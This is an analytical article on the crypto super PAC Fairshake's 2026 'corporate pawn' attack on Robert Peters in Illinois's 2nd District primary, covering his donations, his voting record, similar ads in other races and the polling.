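Peters's work on AI is more relevant to Think Big, the AI-industry group that spent its money promoting Jackson and did not attack Peters. Like the crypto industry, Think Big preferred national rules to state ones. It shared some donors with Fairshake, so part of the money behind the attack came from people who also had an interest in AI policy. There is no evidence that Peters's work on AI influenced Fairshake's decision to oppose him.

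Israel is relevant to the AIPAC-linked spending for Miller, but it does not help explain why Fairshake opposed Peters, because Jackson had also accused Israel of genocide and Fairshake spent nothing against him. Unlike Peters, Jackson had an A from Stand With Crypto.

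## Whether "corporate pawn" was a fair description

Fairshake was right that Peters had taken money from companies, but it offered no evidence that they controlled him. The money almost certainly went to his state senate campaigns, where Illinois allows corporate gifts, not to his congressional campaign, where federal law forbids them. His known votes mostly went against what business groups wanted. Peters also exaggerated when he said after the primary that he "took no corporate money".

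### Federal and state rules on corporate gifts

A company cannot legally give its own money to a candidate for Congress. It can set up a PAC, which collects voluntary contributions from people such as its executives and shareholders. The PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Executives can also give a candidate their own money, up to $3,500 per election in the 2026 campaign. When politicians argue about "corporate money" in a congressional race, they usually mean money from company PACs or, more loosely, from people who work for companies.

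Illinois lets companies give directly to state candidates. A donation page on the fundraising platform Anedot lists the limits for each election cycle as $5,000 from an individual, $10,000 from a corporation, union or association, and $50,000 from a PAC. The state adjusts these limits for inflation, so the current ones are somewhat higher.

Direct gifts of this kind are ordinary in Illinois politics, and many are small. The agricultural company ADM, for example, gave $500 or $1,000 each to five state legislative campaigns of both Democrats and Republicans, according to its *2024 q2 corporate contributions*.

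Peters had both a state campaign account and a federal one. Federal rules bar candidates from transferring state campaign money to a federal campaign, so a company's check to his state senate account could not legally pay for his congressional advertising. He kept the state account open during the House race and used it partly to help other politicians. Transparency USA's *Robert Peters*, a page on a site that tracks state campaign money, lists $15,000 in payments to Karina Villa, a fellow state senator, in February and March 2026.

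### Where the $140,000 came from

Semafor confirmed that Peters had accepted the donations Fairshake cited, but did not name the companies, the years, the account that received the money or the "hedge fund executive". The Intercept reported only that the accusations were based on contributions he had received. Without those details, readers cannot trace the "nearly $140,000" to individual donations or work out its share of everything Peters has raised as a state politician.

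Peters's state account took in only $46,747 from all sources in the 2025–26 election cycle, according to Transparency USA. Even if all of that came from companies, more than $90,000 of Fairshake's figure would have to come from somewhere else. Direct corporate gifts to his House campaign would be illegal, so most of Fairshake's total must date from his earlier state campaigns, unless Fairshake counted money from PACs or individual executives as corporate.

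The $140,000 figure is believable. Peters joined the state senate in 2019, so it would come to about $20,000 a year over the seven years through 2025. Companies also had reasons to want his attention. His Illinois General Assembly biography lists him as chair of the Labor Committee and a member of the committees on energy and public utilities, revenue, and transportation.

Peters's business donors in spring 2025 included two consulting firms, Ben Lazare Consulting, which gave $1,500, and GR Consulting, which gave $500. David Ormsby Inc., the law firm Kasper & Nottage, and a group representing building owners and managers gave $1,000 each. These five gifts total $5,000, or about 11 percent of what the account raised in that cycle. The Illinois Hospital Association's PAC gave another $1,000. Unions and their political funds gave about $27,000, well over half the total.

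None of the larger recent donors is a big, well-known corporation, though that may not have been true in earlier years. A list of the companies behind the $140,000 would make Fairshake's charge much easier to judge, because a $10,000 donation from a utility while Peters sat on the utilities committee would raise more serious questions than $500 from a small consulting firm.

Campaign finance law does not treat the hedge fund executive's personal gift as corporate money, and Fairshake seems to have listed it separately. The executive could legally have given to either account, and even a gift to the House campaign would not have broken Peters's promise to refuse money from corporate PACs.

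In the wording reporters quoted, Fairshake did not say which campaign had received the money. State political committees must report their contributions, and voters can search the reports in Illinois Sunshine, a public database. But someone who got the mailer during a congressional race would naturally have assumed that companies were paying for Peters's congressional campaign, and would have had little reason to check state records.

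### The case for Fairshake's description

Fairshake's best argument is that the donations were real and voters are entitled to consider them. Peters ran for Congress as an opponent of big money in politics, but he had accepted money from companies as a state senator and was still doing so on May 2, 2025, eleven days before he announced his House campaign. A voter could fairly ask whether he rejected corporate money on principle or because doing so helps a candidate in a Democratic congressional primary.

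Juliana Stratton faced the same criticism in the Senate race. Her opponent Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman, accused her of hypocrisy for refusing corporate PAC money after years of accepting corporate contributions to her state campaign funds. His campaign cited reporting by the Chicago Sun-Times, according to Capitol Fax's *Raja unloads on Stratton with his first negative TV ad* (2026). Candidates who move from state to federal politics are easy to attack this way, because their old corporate donations stay on the public record even if they follow stricter rules in the new campaign.

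Voters can also learn something about a politician's relationships from donations. David Weigel, who wrote the Semafor article, told Illinois Public Media that if many people in the pharmaceutical industry give to a candidate, it is reasonable to conclude that the candidate gets along with that industry.

Peters himself treated donations as evidence of a candidate's loyalties. In early 2026 his campaign attacked Donna Miller for raising $39,000 from Trump donors in the last quarter of 2025, according to The Chicagoland Journal. He said this apparently made her "MAGA's candidate of choice". The $39,000 was about 2 percent of what she had raised by late February. Peters also suggested on Facebook that her early silence about the war with Iran was a favor to AIPAC. After the primary, he argued that campaign money shows whom a politician will represent on issues like war and regulation.

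Peters therefore cannot reasonably object to voters judging him by his donors. If $39,000 from Trump supporters was enough to raise doubts about Miller, $140,000 from companies was enough to raise some about Peters. The comparison is not exact, because Miller received her money for the race they were both in, while Peters probably received most of his during earlier campaigns for a different office.

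"Bankrolled by special interests" is also easier to defend than "corporate pawn". Politicians often call unions special interests, and unions supplied most of the money in Peters's state account in its latest cycle. But Fairshake paired the phrase with a figure for corporate money, so readers would have thought of companies. "Bankrolled" also suggests that these donors paid for most of his campaign, and there is no evidence that companies supplied most of the money in either account.

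These arguments support a charge of inconsistency. They do not establish that companies told Peters what to do, which is what "pawn" means.

Ripple alone had given Fairshake more than 300 times the amount that Fairshake held against Peters. This makes Fairshake look hypocritical, but it doesn't affect whether the description of Peters was accurate.

### Peters's denials and his House campaign's donors

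Peters called the attack a lie. On February 24, Rich Miller, who runs Capitol Fax, reported in *Catching up with the congressionals* (2026) that Peters's campaign had demanded that every television station airing Fairshake's ad take it down. Miller described the ad as attacking Peters for selling out to "corporate overlords", so Fairshake probably made a version of the corporate charge on television as well as by mail.

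Stations can refuse an ad from a super PAC, though they generally have to run candidates' own ads without changes. A demand like Peters's is most likely to succeed when an ad contains a false statement of fact. "Pawn" is hard to challenge as false because it is mostly an opinion. Rich Miller did not report that any station had complied.

In a statement in the same post, Peters accused Fairshake of "intentionally lying to Black voters" and listed his progressive endorsements. The endorsements are relevant, since Sanders and Warren would be unlikely to support someone they considered a tool of corporations, but they do not rebut the point about the donations.

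Peters had a better answer in how he funded his House campaign. He pledged to the group End Citizens United that he would refuse corporate PAC money, which is the main legal way for companies to fund a campaign. The pledge does not cover executives who give their own money.

Small donors were important to the campaign from the start. Peters raised more than $175,000 from over 3,000 individual donors in his first 72 hours, according to a campaign announcement in *Sen. Peters reports good haul in first 72 hours* (Rich Miller, 2025). After the primary, he told Illinois Public Media that the campaign had received 30,000 individual contributions averaging less than $21.

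Those last two figures cannot account for all the money Peters raised. Thirty thousand contributions averaging $21 would come to $630,000, and he had raised $1.13 million by February 25. Unless he got the number of contributions or the average wrong, at least $500,000 must have come from other sources, such as larger individual donors, unions or political groups. The gap contradicts his claim in the same interview that his campaign was "entirely funded by grassroots donors" who gave $15 to $20, but it does not show that he took corporate PAC money.

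Peters said he "took no corporate money" in the same answer, while describing his run for Congress. The available evidence supports him if he meant only that campaign, and only money from companies and their PACs. His state account shows that the statement is false as a description of his political career. A listener who did not know about the separate accounts could easily have thought he meant his whole career.

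Neither Fairshake nor Peters distinguished between his state and federal campaigns. Fairshake attacked him in a federal race over money his state campaigns had received, and the wording that reporters quoted did not make that clear. Peters answered with a claim that was true only of the federal race. Fairshake's omission was more serious, because Fairshake mailed the charge to voters and presented it as evidence of corruption.

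### Peters's votes on business issues

Whether Peters was a "corporate pawn" depends mainly on what he did in office. The clearest evidence would be a vote in which he abandoned an earlier position to help a company that had given him money. Reporters quoted the mailer's claims about donations but no claim that he had cast such a vote.

Peters's record on labor issues is evidence against the "corporate pawn" label. He supported a higher minimum wage and had chaired the Labor Committee for two terms, according to End Citizens United. He also voted against right-to-work zones, where employers and unions could not require workers to pay union fees, according to his legislative website. Many employers opposed a higher minimum wage and would have welcomed the zones.

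He also challenged particular industries. Besides supporting the laws on health insurers and cryptocurrency companies, he called for protecting homeowners from insurance rate increases.

The cryptocurrency vote shows that Peters was willing to regulate a rich and politically active industry, but it doesn't show that he would vote against his own donors, because none of the companies known to have given to him was a cryptocurrency firm. His votes on insurance have the same limitation. A senator could be tough on industries that had given him nothing and still do favors for his donors.

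Some of his positions did help business interests. Senator Robert Peters' *Senate committee hears Peters-backed legislation* (2025) describes a tax credit for affordable housing development that he promoted in April 2025. Developers could benefit from such a credit, and 19 days after the hearing his state account recorded the $1,000 from the building owners' group. At least ten other donors, including several unions, have gifts recorded on the same day, which suggests a fundraising event rather than a reward for the tax credit. Affordable housing is also a common progressive cause, and Peters didn't need a $1,000 check to support it. Hospitals also stood to gain from limits on insurers, but so did patients.

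Peters's relationship with unions shows why a match between donations and votes proves little by itself. Unions were the largest group of recent donors to his state account, and he usually voted the way they wanted. By Fairshake's reasoning, "union pawn" would describe him better than "corporate pawn". But Peters had worked as a progressive organizer before he held office, and unions probably supported him because he already agreed with them. Companies may have given to him because he had influence over their business, whether or not they expected him to take their side.

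Without the names of the companies behind the $140,000, nobody can compare all of Peters's votes with his donors' interests, so it remains possible that he cast a vote as a favor to a corporate donor. Fairshake had the list of donations and good reason to publicize such a vote if it had found one.

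## Why a corporate-funded group used anti-corporate language

Fairshake probably called Peters a "corporate pawn" because its consultants expected Democratic primary voters to care much more about corporate influence than about cryptocurrency rules. This is an inference, because Fairshake declined to discuss the wording and no public poll, script or memo explains it. The best evidence comes from similar ads in other races and from people who have watched Fairshake work.

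### Weigel's "bizarro-world" argument

David Weigel wrote in Semafor that super PACs were giving candidates "bizarro-world branding", a reference to the planet in Superman comics where everything is backward. His examples came from Chicago, where a corporate-funded group was attacking a democratic socialist as a tool of corporations and other groups were presenting centrists as progressives.

Weigel explained the anti-corporate language by distinguishing the donors who pay for the ads from the strategists who write them. The donors want a policy, such as lighter regulation of cryptocurrency. The strategists have to win a particular primary, so they write what they think its voters want to hear. Weigel compared the ads to cordyceps, a parasitic fungus that takes over its host, because they copied the Democratic Party's language to harm the party.

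The practice is older than the crypto industry's super PACs. Weigel told Illinois Public Media that he first saw it in 2021, when pro-Israel money helped defeat Nina Turner, a former leader in Sanders's presidential campaign who was running for Congress in Ohio. The ads presented her as disloyal to Joe Biden, who was popular with Democrats at the time, and did not call her anti-Israel.

By 2026 some groups were attacking progressives for not being progressive enough. Axios' *AIPAC's plan to sink progressives* (2026) describes two campaigns by Chicago Progressive Partnership, which shared donors and a treasurer with other AIPAC-linked groups. In the 8th District it attacked Junaid Ahmed, a critic of Israel, for his personal wealth and used an old investment in Tesla to tie him to Elon Musk. In the 9th it brought up Republican opinions that Kat Abughazaleh had published in her high school newspaper.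 The two campaigns cost about $1.6 million.

NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that many of the outside groups' ads in the four open Chicago-area House races skipped the funders' own concerns, such as Gaza or cryptocurrency, and focused on issues popular with Democrats. Brown of the Associated Press also reported that the AI and crypto groups' ads and fliers "only occasionally alluded to their industries".

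### How the message works

To make an ad like this, a consultant can find something primary voters dislike, search the target's record for a fact that ties them to it, and then write the ad without mentioning the funder's own issue.

The attack on Peters fits this description. Many Democratic voters distrust corporations, and Peters had accepted donations from companies. Fairshake used those donations to appeal to that distrust. The wording reporters quoted did not mention cryptocurrency. Nobody outside Fairshake knows whether its consultants worked this way.

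The accusation also targeted Peters's main strength. He had Sanders's endorsement and was running as an opponent of big money, so an ad calling him too left-wing might have won him votes. An ad about corporate donations gave the voters most likely to support him a reason to doubt him. Abughazaleh thought Chicago Progressive Partnership was trying to "peel away voters" from her in the same way.

Attacking a candidate from the left can backfire by helping someone further left. In a February special election in New Jersey, AIPAC's super PAC spent nearly $2 million attacking former congressman Tom Malinowski, partly over his votes in favor of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Malinowski lost the nomination to Analilia Mejia, a pro-Palestinian progressive who was not AIPAC's preferred candidate. Fairshake took less of a risk in the 2nd District because Peters's two main rivals both had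 an A from Stand With Crypto.

Fairshake also had good reasons not to mention cryptocurrency. Most voters have no settled view of it. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told the Associated Press that public opinion about the technology industry's political groups "isn't very well formed". An ad about the Illinois law would have had to explain the law, and many Democrats might have liked a candidate who voted for consumer protections.

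Drawing attention to the sponsor could also have hurt. Jake Lewis, who advised both Peters and Daniel Biss, a candidate in the 9th District, told NOTUS that candidates should talk every day about the money being spent against them, because it was "toxic" and could sink an opponent. Juliana Stratton tried this in the Senate race. Rich Miller (2026) reported in *Statewide stuff (Updated x2)* that on February 27 she held what her campaign called an emergency press conference about the "MAGA-funded, crypto industry super PAC" advertising against her. One reader commented on the post that crypto's decision to target Stratton might have convinced them to vote for her. Another thought the "vast, vast majority" of people would never understand who was behind the ad. Readers of a state politics newsletter are hardly typical voters, but if both were right, Fairshake was wise to keep cryptocurrency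 out of its ads.

### Similar ads in other races

The closest parallel is Fairshake's campaign against Katie Porter, a progressive congresswoman who ran for the Senate in California in 2024 and lost in the primary. Fairshake spent about $10 million opposing her, according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Fairshake ran an ad linking her to donations from "Big Pharma, Big Oil and the Big Bank executives". The Sacramento Bee checked the accusation and rated it "mostly false". Porter called the ad dishonest, and her campaign said she had never accepted corporate PAC money and refused contributions from executives in all three industries. CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) noted that she had not been one of the more outspoken critics of cryptocurrency, apart from complaints about its energy use.

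Fairshake used an old criminal case against La Shawn Ford in the 7th District. Federal prosecutors charged him with 17 counts of bank fraud in 2012, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanor tax charge. A Fairshake television ad highlighted the indictment but left out how the case ended, according to The Intercept. Another ad, which Illinois Public Media played on air, accused him of "corruption, fraud, self-dealing". Local news outlets called the indictment ad misleading, and Ford's campaign sent Fairshake a cease-and-desist letter.

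The mailers that tied Stratton to ICE probably came from a different group. A caller to Illinois Public Media remembered getting at least five of them shortly before the primary and said the sponsor was called something like Progressive Values Illinois. Supporters of Raja Krishnamoorthi, Stratton's main rival, backed a super PAC of that name, according to The American Prospect (2026). It spent hundreds of thousands of dollars supporting Robin Kelly and opposing Stratton. The link to ICE was thin. CoreCivic, a private prison company that works for the agency, had given money to the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association, which was helping Stratton. Weigel said Stratton's campaign found that the mailers backfired, because they made her better known and few Democrats believed that JB Pritzker's lieutenant governor was pro-ICE. That finding deserves some caution because it came from the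 candidate under attack.

Super PACs used the same approach to promote candidates. Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman running in the 8th District, was once known as "Wall Street's favorite Democrat". Think Big, the AI-industry super PAC that supported Jackson in the 2nd District, spent more than $1 million on ads presenting her as a critic of Wall Street banks and a champion of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to The New Republic's *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism*. Elect Chicago Women, an AIPAC-linked group, promoted her as an architect of Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law. *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois* (Weigel, 2026) pointed out that she had been famously reluctant to support the law.

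Fairshake had made almost the same accusation two years earlier, in a different state, against Porter, who like Peters was a progressive who refused corporate PAC money. It probably had the argument ready and looked for donations to support it. The evidence was stronger against Peters, who had accepted the donations, while the Bee found the claim about Porter misleading.

Fairshake does not always use anti-corporate language, though. It attacked Ford over an indictment and Stratton over her ties to a convicted former speaker of the Illinois House. The common theme in the Illinois ads is corruption. As far as the reported ads show, Fairshake had no criminal case or disgraced patron to use against Peters, so his corporate donations may have been the best material it could find.

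### Fairshake's own statements

Fairshake has been open about its goals. In October 2026 its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, called it an "issue-focused organization" and said it backed "pro-crypto candidates who support American innovation in both parties", according to Roll Call's *Crypto industry PAC gives to 32 House incumbents, on both sides* (2026). He did not explain why the group would leave that issue out of its ads.

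Fairshake came closest to explaining its anti-corporate language in its 2024 statement on Porter, which CoinDesk published. It said that "despite her claims" she had taken money from banks, drug companies and oil companies, and that a super PAC supporting her was misleading Californians about her record. The statement presented the ad as a correction and did not mention her views on cryptocurrency.

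Fairshake could defend the attack on Peters in the same way, as a correction to a candidate who had judged a rival by her donors. Few voters in the district were likely to choose a candidate based on rules for cryptocurrency exchanges, and an advertiser has no duty to spend money on a subject voters do not care about. Fairshake has not made this argument about Peters, but it follows from what it said about Porter.

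A former Coinbase employee told the New Yorker's Charles Duhigg that Fairshake's aim was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", not "explaining how crypto works, or anything like that". Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) repeated the remark about reelection. The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror*, an article critical of the industry, quotes another of Duhigg's sources, a person familiar with Fairshake, who said its message to politicians who oppose crypto was "we will tear you apart".

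Neither person was speaking officially for Fairshake, and both comments date from 2024. If the comments are accurate, Fairshake did not need to mention cryptocurrency to voters, because politicians would understand why it was spending the money and the ads only had to turn voters against the candidate.

### Ordinary campaigning

Weigel's account could be true even if no one at Fairshake wanted to confuse voters about what progressives stand for. Campaigns hire consultants to win, and consultants choose the argument they expect to work best. Fairshake's network also supports Republicans, so the mailer is not a reliable guide to what its donors think about corporations.

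Democrats used the same methods on each other in Illinois without help from the crypto industry. State Rep. Andrade's campaign sent mailers connecting his opponent, Alvelo-Rivera, to ICE. Capitol Fax (2026) wrote that Andrade was "really stretching" to make the connection, and Alvelo-Rivera called the mailers "defamation and lies". In the Senate race, Krishnamoorthi's campaign used the CoreCivic donation in a television ad, and a super PAC that Pritzker funded ran an ad criticizing Krishnamoorthi for taking donations from an ICE contractor while voting to fund the agency (Capitol Fax, 2026).

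Fairshake used a standard argument in Democratic primaries, that a candidate serves the people who give them money. Peters himself had attacked Donna Miller over her donors.

Unlike with these attacks, voters could not have worked out from Fairshake's mail about Peters what the sponsor wanted from Congress. Pritzker wanted his lieutenant governor to win, and voters could easily see that, since he appeared in her best-known ad. Andrade was trying to keep his own seat.

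Weigel called much of the messaging "manipulative" and thought it was making the candidates look smaller, because they spent more money and used up more favors portraying rivals with super PAC support as shills.

### Deception and anti-corruption politics

Peters thought Fairshake was trying to fool people. He told Illinois Public Media that the crypto industry knew the public disliked what it did, so it borrowed "the language of the progressive movement" to attack a progressive. He thought this was especially unfair in a working-class district, where people with two jobs have little time to check who paid for an ad.

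Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the crypto industry, was more worried about the long-term effects. He told The Intercept that "one of the most corrupt actors in the country" was trying to take over an anti-corruption argument, and that this could make it harder for "a genuine anti-corruption politics" to succeed. If well-funded groups call every candidate corrupt, voters may stop believing the charge even when it is true, and may find it harder to recognize candidates who do refuse corporate money.

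Another drawback, according to Weigel, is that election results cannot show whether the public supports the rules the industry wants, because the ads never mention cryptocurrency. A candidate can win with the industry's help and vote for its bills without ever having to defend them to voters.

There is strong evidence that Fairshake hid its motive, since it avoided mentioning cryptocurrency in its attacks on Peters, Ford and Stratton, and its name doesn't indicate which industry funds it. The evidence that it lied about Peters is weaker, because he had taken the donations and "pawn" is an opinion. Weigel said Democrats were angrier at the AIPAC-linked groups because those groups kept their donors secret until after the vote.

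Hauser was making a prediction, and nobody has measured whether ads like these reduce trust in anti-corruption candidates. The concern is reasonable, but some candidates who campaigned against super PAC money won in Illinois the day Peters lost, so that message had not stopped working there.

### The popularity of populist ideas

Some progressives found the ads encouraging. The New Republic argued that corporate-funded groups would not use populist themes so heavily "if they did not resonate with voters". These groups can afford polling and have good reason to be realistic about what people want to hear. When they promote a centrist by saying she took on Wall Street, they are admitting that opposition to Wall Street is popular.

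Adam Green, co-founder of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which works to elect anti-corporate candidates, told the Associated Press that corporate money was being used to paint "corporate-backed candidates as fearless progressives". The question for him was whether Democrats would elect people who believed in these positions or only gave "lip service" to them.

The New Republic also suggested that the advertising might affect the candidates who benefit from it. In North Carolina, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which has received money that originally came from Anthropic, spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee against a progressive challenger. Its ads praised her for trying to make the very rich "pay their fair share". She won by less than one percentage point and promised in her victory speech to work for Medicare for All and a Green New Deal, although she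 was not usually associated with either. Her votes in Congress will be better evidence than her speech of whether the ads influenced her.

This argument fits the ads promoting Bean and Foushee better than the attack on Peters. Those ads presented the candidates as supporters of particular populist policies. Fairshake told voters that Peters was a hypocrite who had taken corporate money, which could bother people who have no strong views on banks or taxes. The choice of language suggests that Fairshake thought "corporate" was a damaging word in a Democratic primary, but it is weak evidence about what voters want in a general election, or even about whether Fairshake's consultants were right about this primary.

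### Free speech and everyone's super PACs

Fairshake's spending was legal. PolitiFact noted in its article on Porter that the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision allows this kind of spending. Defenders of that decision see negative ads as political speech and would rather let voters judge an unfair ad than let the government decide which ads are fair. On this view, Peters and his allies were free to answer Fairshake, as they did.

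Krishnamoorthi added that his opponents were in no position to complain. He told Semafor that Stratton had started the race with "four or five super PACs coming in for her" because her campaign could not raise enough money itself. Pritzker had put at least $5 million into one of them. But Krishnamoorthi also said he would "like to be in a different campaign finance world".

Reporters pressed Stratton on the same point at her press conference about Fairshake. One noted that the lieutenant governors' association had taken corporate money, and that Jennifer Pritzker, a former Trump supporter, had given $1 million to a super PAC backing Stratton. Stratton replied that the association was returning the money and that she was taking no corporate PAC money in the race. Like Peters, she distinguished between contributions to her own campaign and money given to groups connected to her.

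Rich Miller recalled that Kelly, whose seat Peters was seeking, won her first primary in the 2nd District in 2013 mainly because Michael Bloomberg's super PAC spent $2.3 million on the race. Peters also had some outside help.

The complaint about hypocrisy is fair, but a misleading ad is still misleading if the other side has a super PAC. Legality doesn't settle whether Fairshake treated voters honestly either, because the law allows many claims that a careful reader would object to.

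### After March

Groups unconnected to Fairshake kept using the approach after the Illinois primary. Campaign finance reports filed in June showed that Republicans were behind several pop-up super PACs, including Lead Left PAC and Real Change PAC, according to Axios' *Political dirty tricks upend midterm races across the country* (2026). In New Jersey, Real Change PAC sent mail accusing Rebecca Bennett, a Democrat running for the House, of "standing with ICE". Popular Information's *Email exposes GOP dirty tricks operation* reported that the PAC also ran an ad calling another candidate, Baldacci, the "yes man of dark money DC", although its own money had come through groups that hid the original donors.

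These groups went further than Fairshake by pretending to be progressive organizations. The ICE accusation against Bennett was much like the one against Stratton, which suggests that consultants in both parties saw it as an effective way to attack a Democrat in 2026.

Fairshake continued to oppose critics of the industry. In September, the month the Senate blocked a bill on cryptocurrency markets, the group announced plans to spend $30 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat trying to return to the Senate. Brown had been skeptical of cryptocurrency as chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and could lead the committee again if he won and Democrats took the majority. In October, Fairshake named 32 House members it would support, and Vetter told Roll Call that the group wanted to keep building "the largest pro-crypto caucus in American history".

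## How the race ended and whether the attack changed it

Peters lost to Donna Miller by 23,544 votes, a margin more than twice his own vote total. Fairshake's attack may well have reduced his support, but he probably would have lost without it. He polled at 5 percent in December, more than two months before the attack began, and groups backing Miller or Jackson spent about seven times as much as Fairshake did. No public poll covers the weeks when the ads ran, so nobody can measure their effect directly.

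### The count

The Associated Press called the race for Miller at 8:16 on election night, according to the Chicago Tribune's report by Sheridan, Johnson and Freitag, *Cook County Commissioner Donna Miller wins Illinois' 2nd District*. Miller had 34,034 votes (40.4 percent), Jackson 24,321 (28.9 percent) and Peters 10,490 (12.4 percent) in the official totals, which appeared a month later in Shaw Local's *Will County's official March 2026 primary election results* (2026). Yumeka Brown, a commissioner of Chicago's regional water agency, came fourth with 8,534. The ten candidates on the ballot received 84,296 votes in total.

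Miller won the seat on November 3 with 73.1 percent of the vote, beating the Republican, Michael Noack, by 164,725 votes to 60,503.

Peters did much better in Chicago than elsewhere. He won 22.6 percent of the vote in the city's part of the district (3,929 of 17,362 votes), according to unofficial returns from the Chicago Board of Elections dated March 31. That put him third, behind Miller with 34.2 percent and Jackson with 30 percent. About four fifths of the district's vote came from the suburbs and the rural counties to the south. He won just under 10 percent there and finished fourth, behind Yumeka Brown, based on subtracting the city's returns from the official totals.

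This pattern suggests that many voters did not know Peters. He represented part of the South Side in the state senate, so few people farther south would have seen his name on a ballot before. The pattern does not show whether the ads hurt him. Voters who already knew him may have been less likely to believe Fairshake, or he may have been weak outside the city even without the ads.

### Peters's case that the ads mattered

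Peters conceded on election night and blamed "Trump-aligned super PACs" that he said had spent millions to buy the seat, according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Peters Concedes 2nd Congressional District Primary, Cites Heavy Super PAC Spending* (2026). He also said he had been outspent by more than 11 to 1.

The known totals do not match that ratio. Outside groups spent about $6.7 million attacking Peters or helping Miller and Jackson, roughly five times the $1.3 million his campaign said it had raised. Adding the money Miller and Jackson had raised themselves by late February brings the ratio to about seven to one.

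Peters told Illinois Public Media that the ads were "pretty influential" for two reasons. The first was that they stopped his support from growing. He said polling had shown that it rose a lot when he could get his message to voters, and that the groups against him wanted to prevent that.

He gave no figures, but campaigns often run polls that work this way. The pollster asks people whom they support, reads them a favorable description of a candidate, and then asks again. An unfamiliar candidate usually gains, because respondents have heard only good things about the person. A large gain is a sign that the candidate could win more support, but it doesn't predict the result well, because voters in a real campaign also hear from the other candidates.

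Fairshake's spending against Peters is only weak evidence that it thought he could win, because a group that rich can afford to guard against a small risk. Fairshake seems to have stopped buying ads about a week before the vote, perhaps because it no longer considered him a threat.

Peters's second reason was that the spending scared off potential donors. He said national progressive donors tend to prefer college towns and upper-middle-class areas to working-class districts like his. When those donors saw how much crypto, AI and AIPAC-linked groups were spending, they saved their limited money for other races.

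Peters's own fundraising sped up in the last three weeks of the race. He had raised $1,130,677 by February 25, a week after Politico reported that the attack was coming, and his final total was more than $1.3 million. He therefore raised at least $169,000 in those three weeks, or about $59,000 a week, compared with an average of about $27,500 a week until then. Donations usually speed up before an election, so he might have raised even more without the attack, but these figures give no sign that it scared off his donors.

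Some of his allies also kept working for him. Members of The People's Lobby, a progressive organizing group, knocked on tens of thousands of doors in the district, according to its post-election statement *A Mixed Night for Progressives*. They also raised money for digital messages that reached hundreds of thousands of voters. Other groups may have stayed out because of the money on the other side, but Peters named none in the interview. The only ally that reporters have identified as backing out decided to do so four months before Fairshake's first mailing.

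### The dispute with Leaders We Deserve

That ally was Leaders We Deserve, a PAC founded by the activist David Hogg to help young progressives win Democratic primaries. It endorsed Peters in May 2025. People close to his campaign, speaking anonymously in Axios' *David Hogg's PAC leaves some Dem campaigns fuming*, said the group then called Peters a top priority, promised him a "sizable investment" and told an ally of the campaign that it would spend $1 million on the race and announce the commitment publicly. They said it told the campaign in October that it would not invest.

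The same people said Leaders We Deserve had urged Peters to moderate his image, and had encouraged him to write a position paper for AIPAC and not to accept an endorsement from Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing challengers. Matilda Bress, a spokesperson for Leaders We Deserve, replied that it was proud to be a partner of Justice Democrats. Several progressive operatives told Axios that the leadership of Leaders We Deserve had changed since its early dealings with Peters, and that the group had become more clearly opposed to AIPAC.

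Bress said Leaders We Deserve had worked closely with Peters, helped pay for two polls and found "absolutely no path to victory for him". She said that his 28-point loss confirmed the decision and that the group's 250,000 small donors did not expect it to "light millions on fire".

The timing supports Leaders We Deserve on one point, since Fairshake's attack cannot have caused a decision made in October. If the campaign's sources are right about the $1 million, Peters lost more from this change of plans than Fairshake spent against him.

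Peters's 28-point loss doesn't prove that the group was right, because nobody knows how he would have done with the $1 million. Bress also had an interest in defending the decision, and Axios reported no numbers from the two polls. Another campaign had made a similar complaint. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the group had backed out of a $400,000 commitment to Irene Shin, a candidate in Virginia. But the group does spend money on races it thinks it can win, and it bought $400,000 in ads for Nida Allam, who narrowly lost to Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina.

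Peters and Leaders We Deserve could both be right about the polling. Peters might have gained a lot of support with more advertising and still had no realistic chance of beating Miller and Jackson.

### What the polls show

Two polls of the district became public before the primary, both from Peters's rivals. Jackson's exploratory committee commissioned the first, a telephone survey of 500 voters on July 21–24, 2025, according to Suburban Chicagoland's *Friends of Jesse Jackson Jr. for Congress 2026 Exploratory Committee Launches Outreach* (2025). Global Strategy Group conducted the second, interviewing 400 likely primary voters on December 1–3. Miller's campaign released it a month later, and Capitol Fax published the main findings in a post collected in Miller and Miller (2026), *Polls*.

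| Candidate | July poll | December poll | Primary vote | Raised by February 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donna Miller | 10% | 9% | 40.4% | $1,971,084 |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | 21% | 24% | 28.9% | $288,250 |
| Robert Peters | 4% | 5% | 12.4% | $1,130,677 |
| Yumeka Brown | 11% | 9% | 10.1% | $106,684 |
| Willie Preston | 3% | 6% | 2.9% | $138,048 |
| Undecided | 43% | 44% | | |

Some published tables list 45 percent undecided for December. Campaigns tend to release favorable polls, so both polls deserve some caution, but they agree closely about Peters. His rise from 4 to 5 percent is within sampling error, which is about two points for a figure that small.

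Peters was polling poorly before Fairshake spent anything. By the December poll, he had been running for almost seven months and had raised far more than Jackson, but he was well behind Jackson and at best level with several less prominent candidates.

The early polls cannot show how Peters would have done without the attack. In December, more than four in ten voters were undecided, and most voters did not know most of the candidates. Miller had only 9 percent then, four points more than Peters, and won easily. In the Senate race, Juliana Stratton had 10 percent in an early January poll, with 46 percent undecided, according to Emerson College Polling's *Majority (84%) Undecided in Republican Senate Primary* (2026). Like Miller, she won with about 40 percent.

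Peters more than doubled his share between December and the primary, and only Miller gained more. He could have climbed slowly to 12 percent with the ads doing little harm, or reached 20 percent by mid-February and then lost much of it because of Fairshake. The December poll and the final count are consistent with either. Polls from mid-February and early March could have shown which happened.

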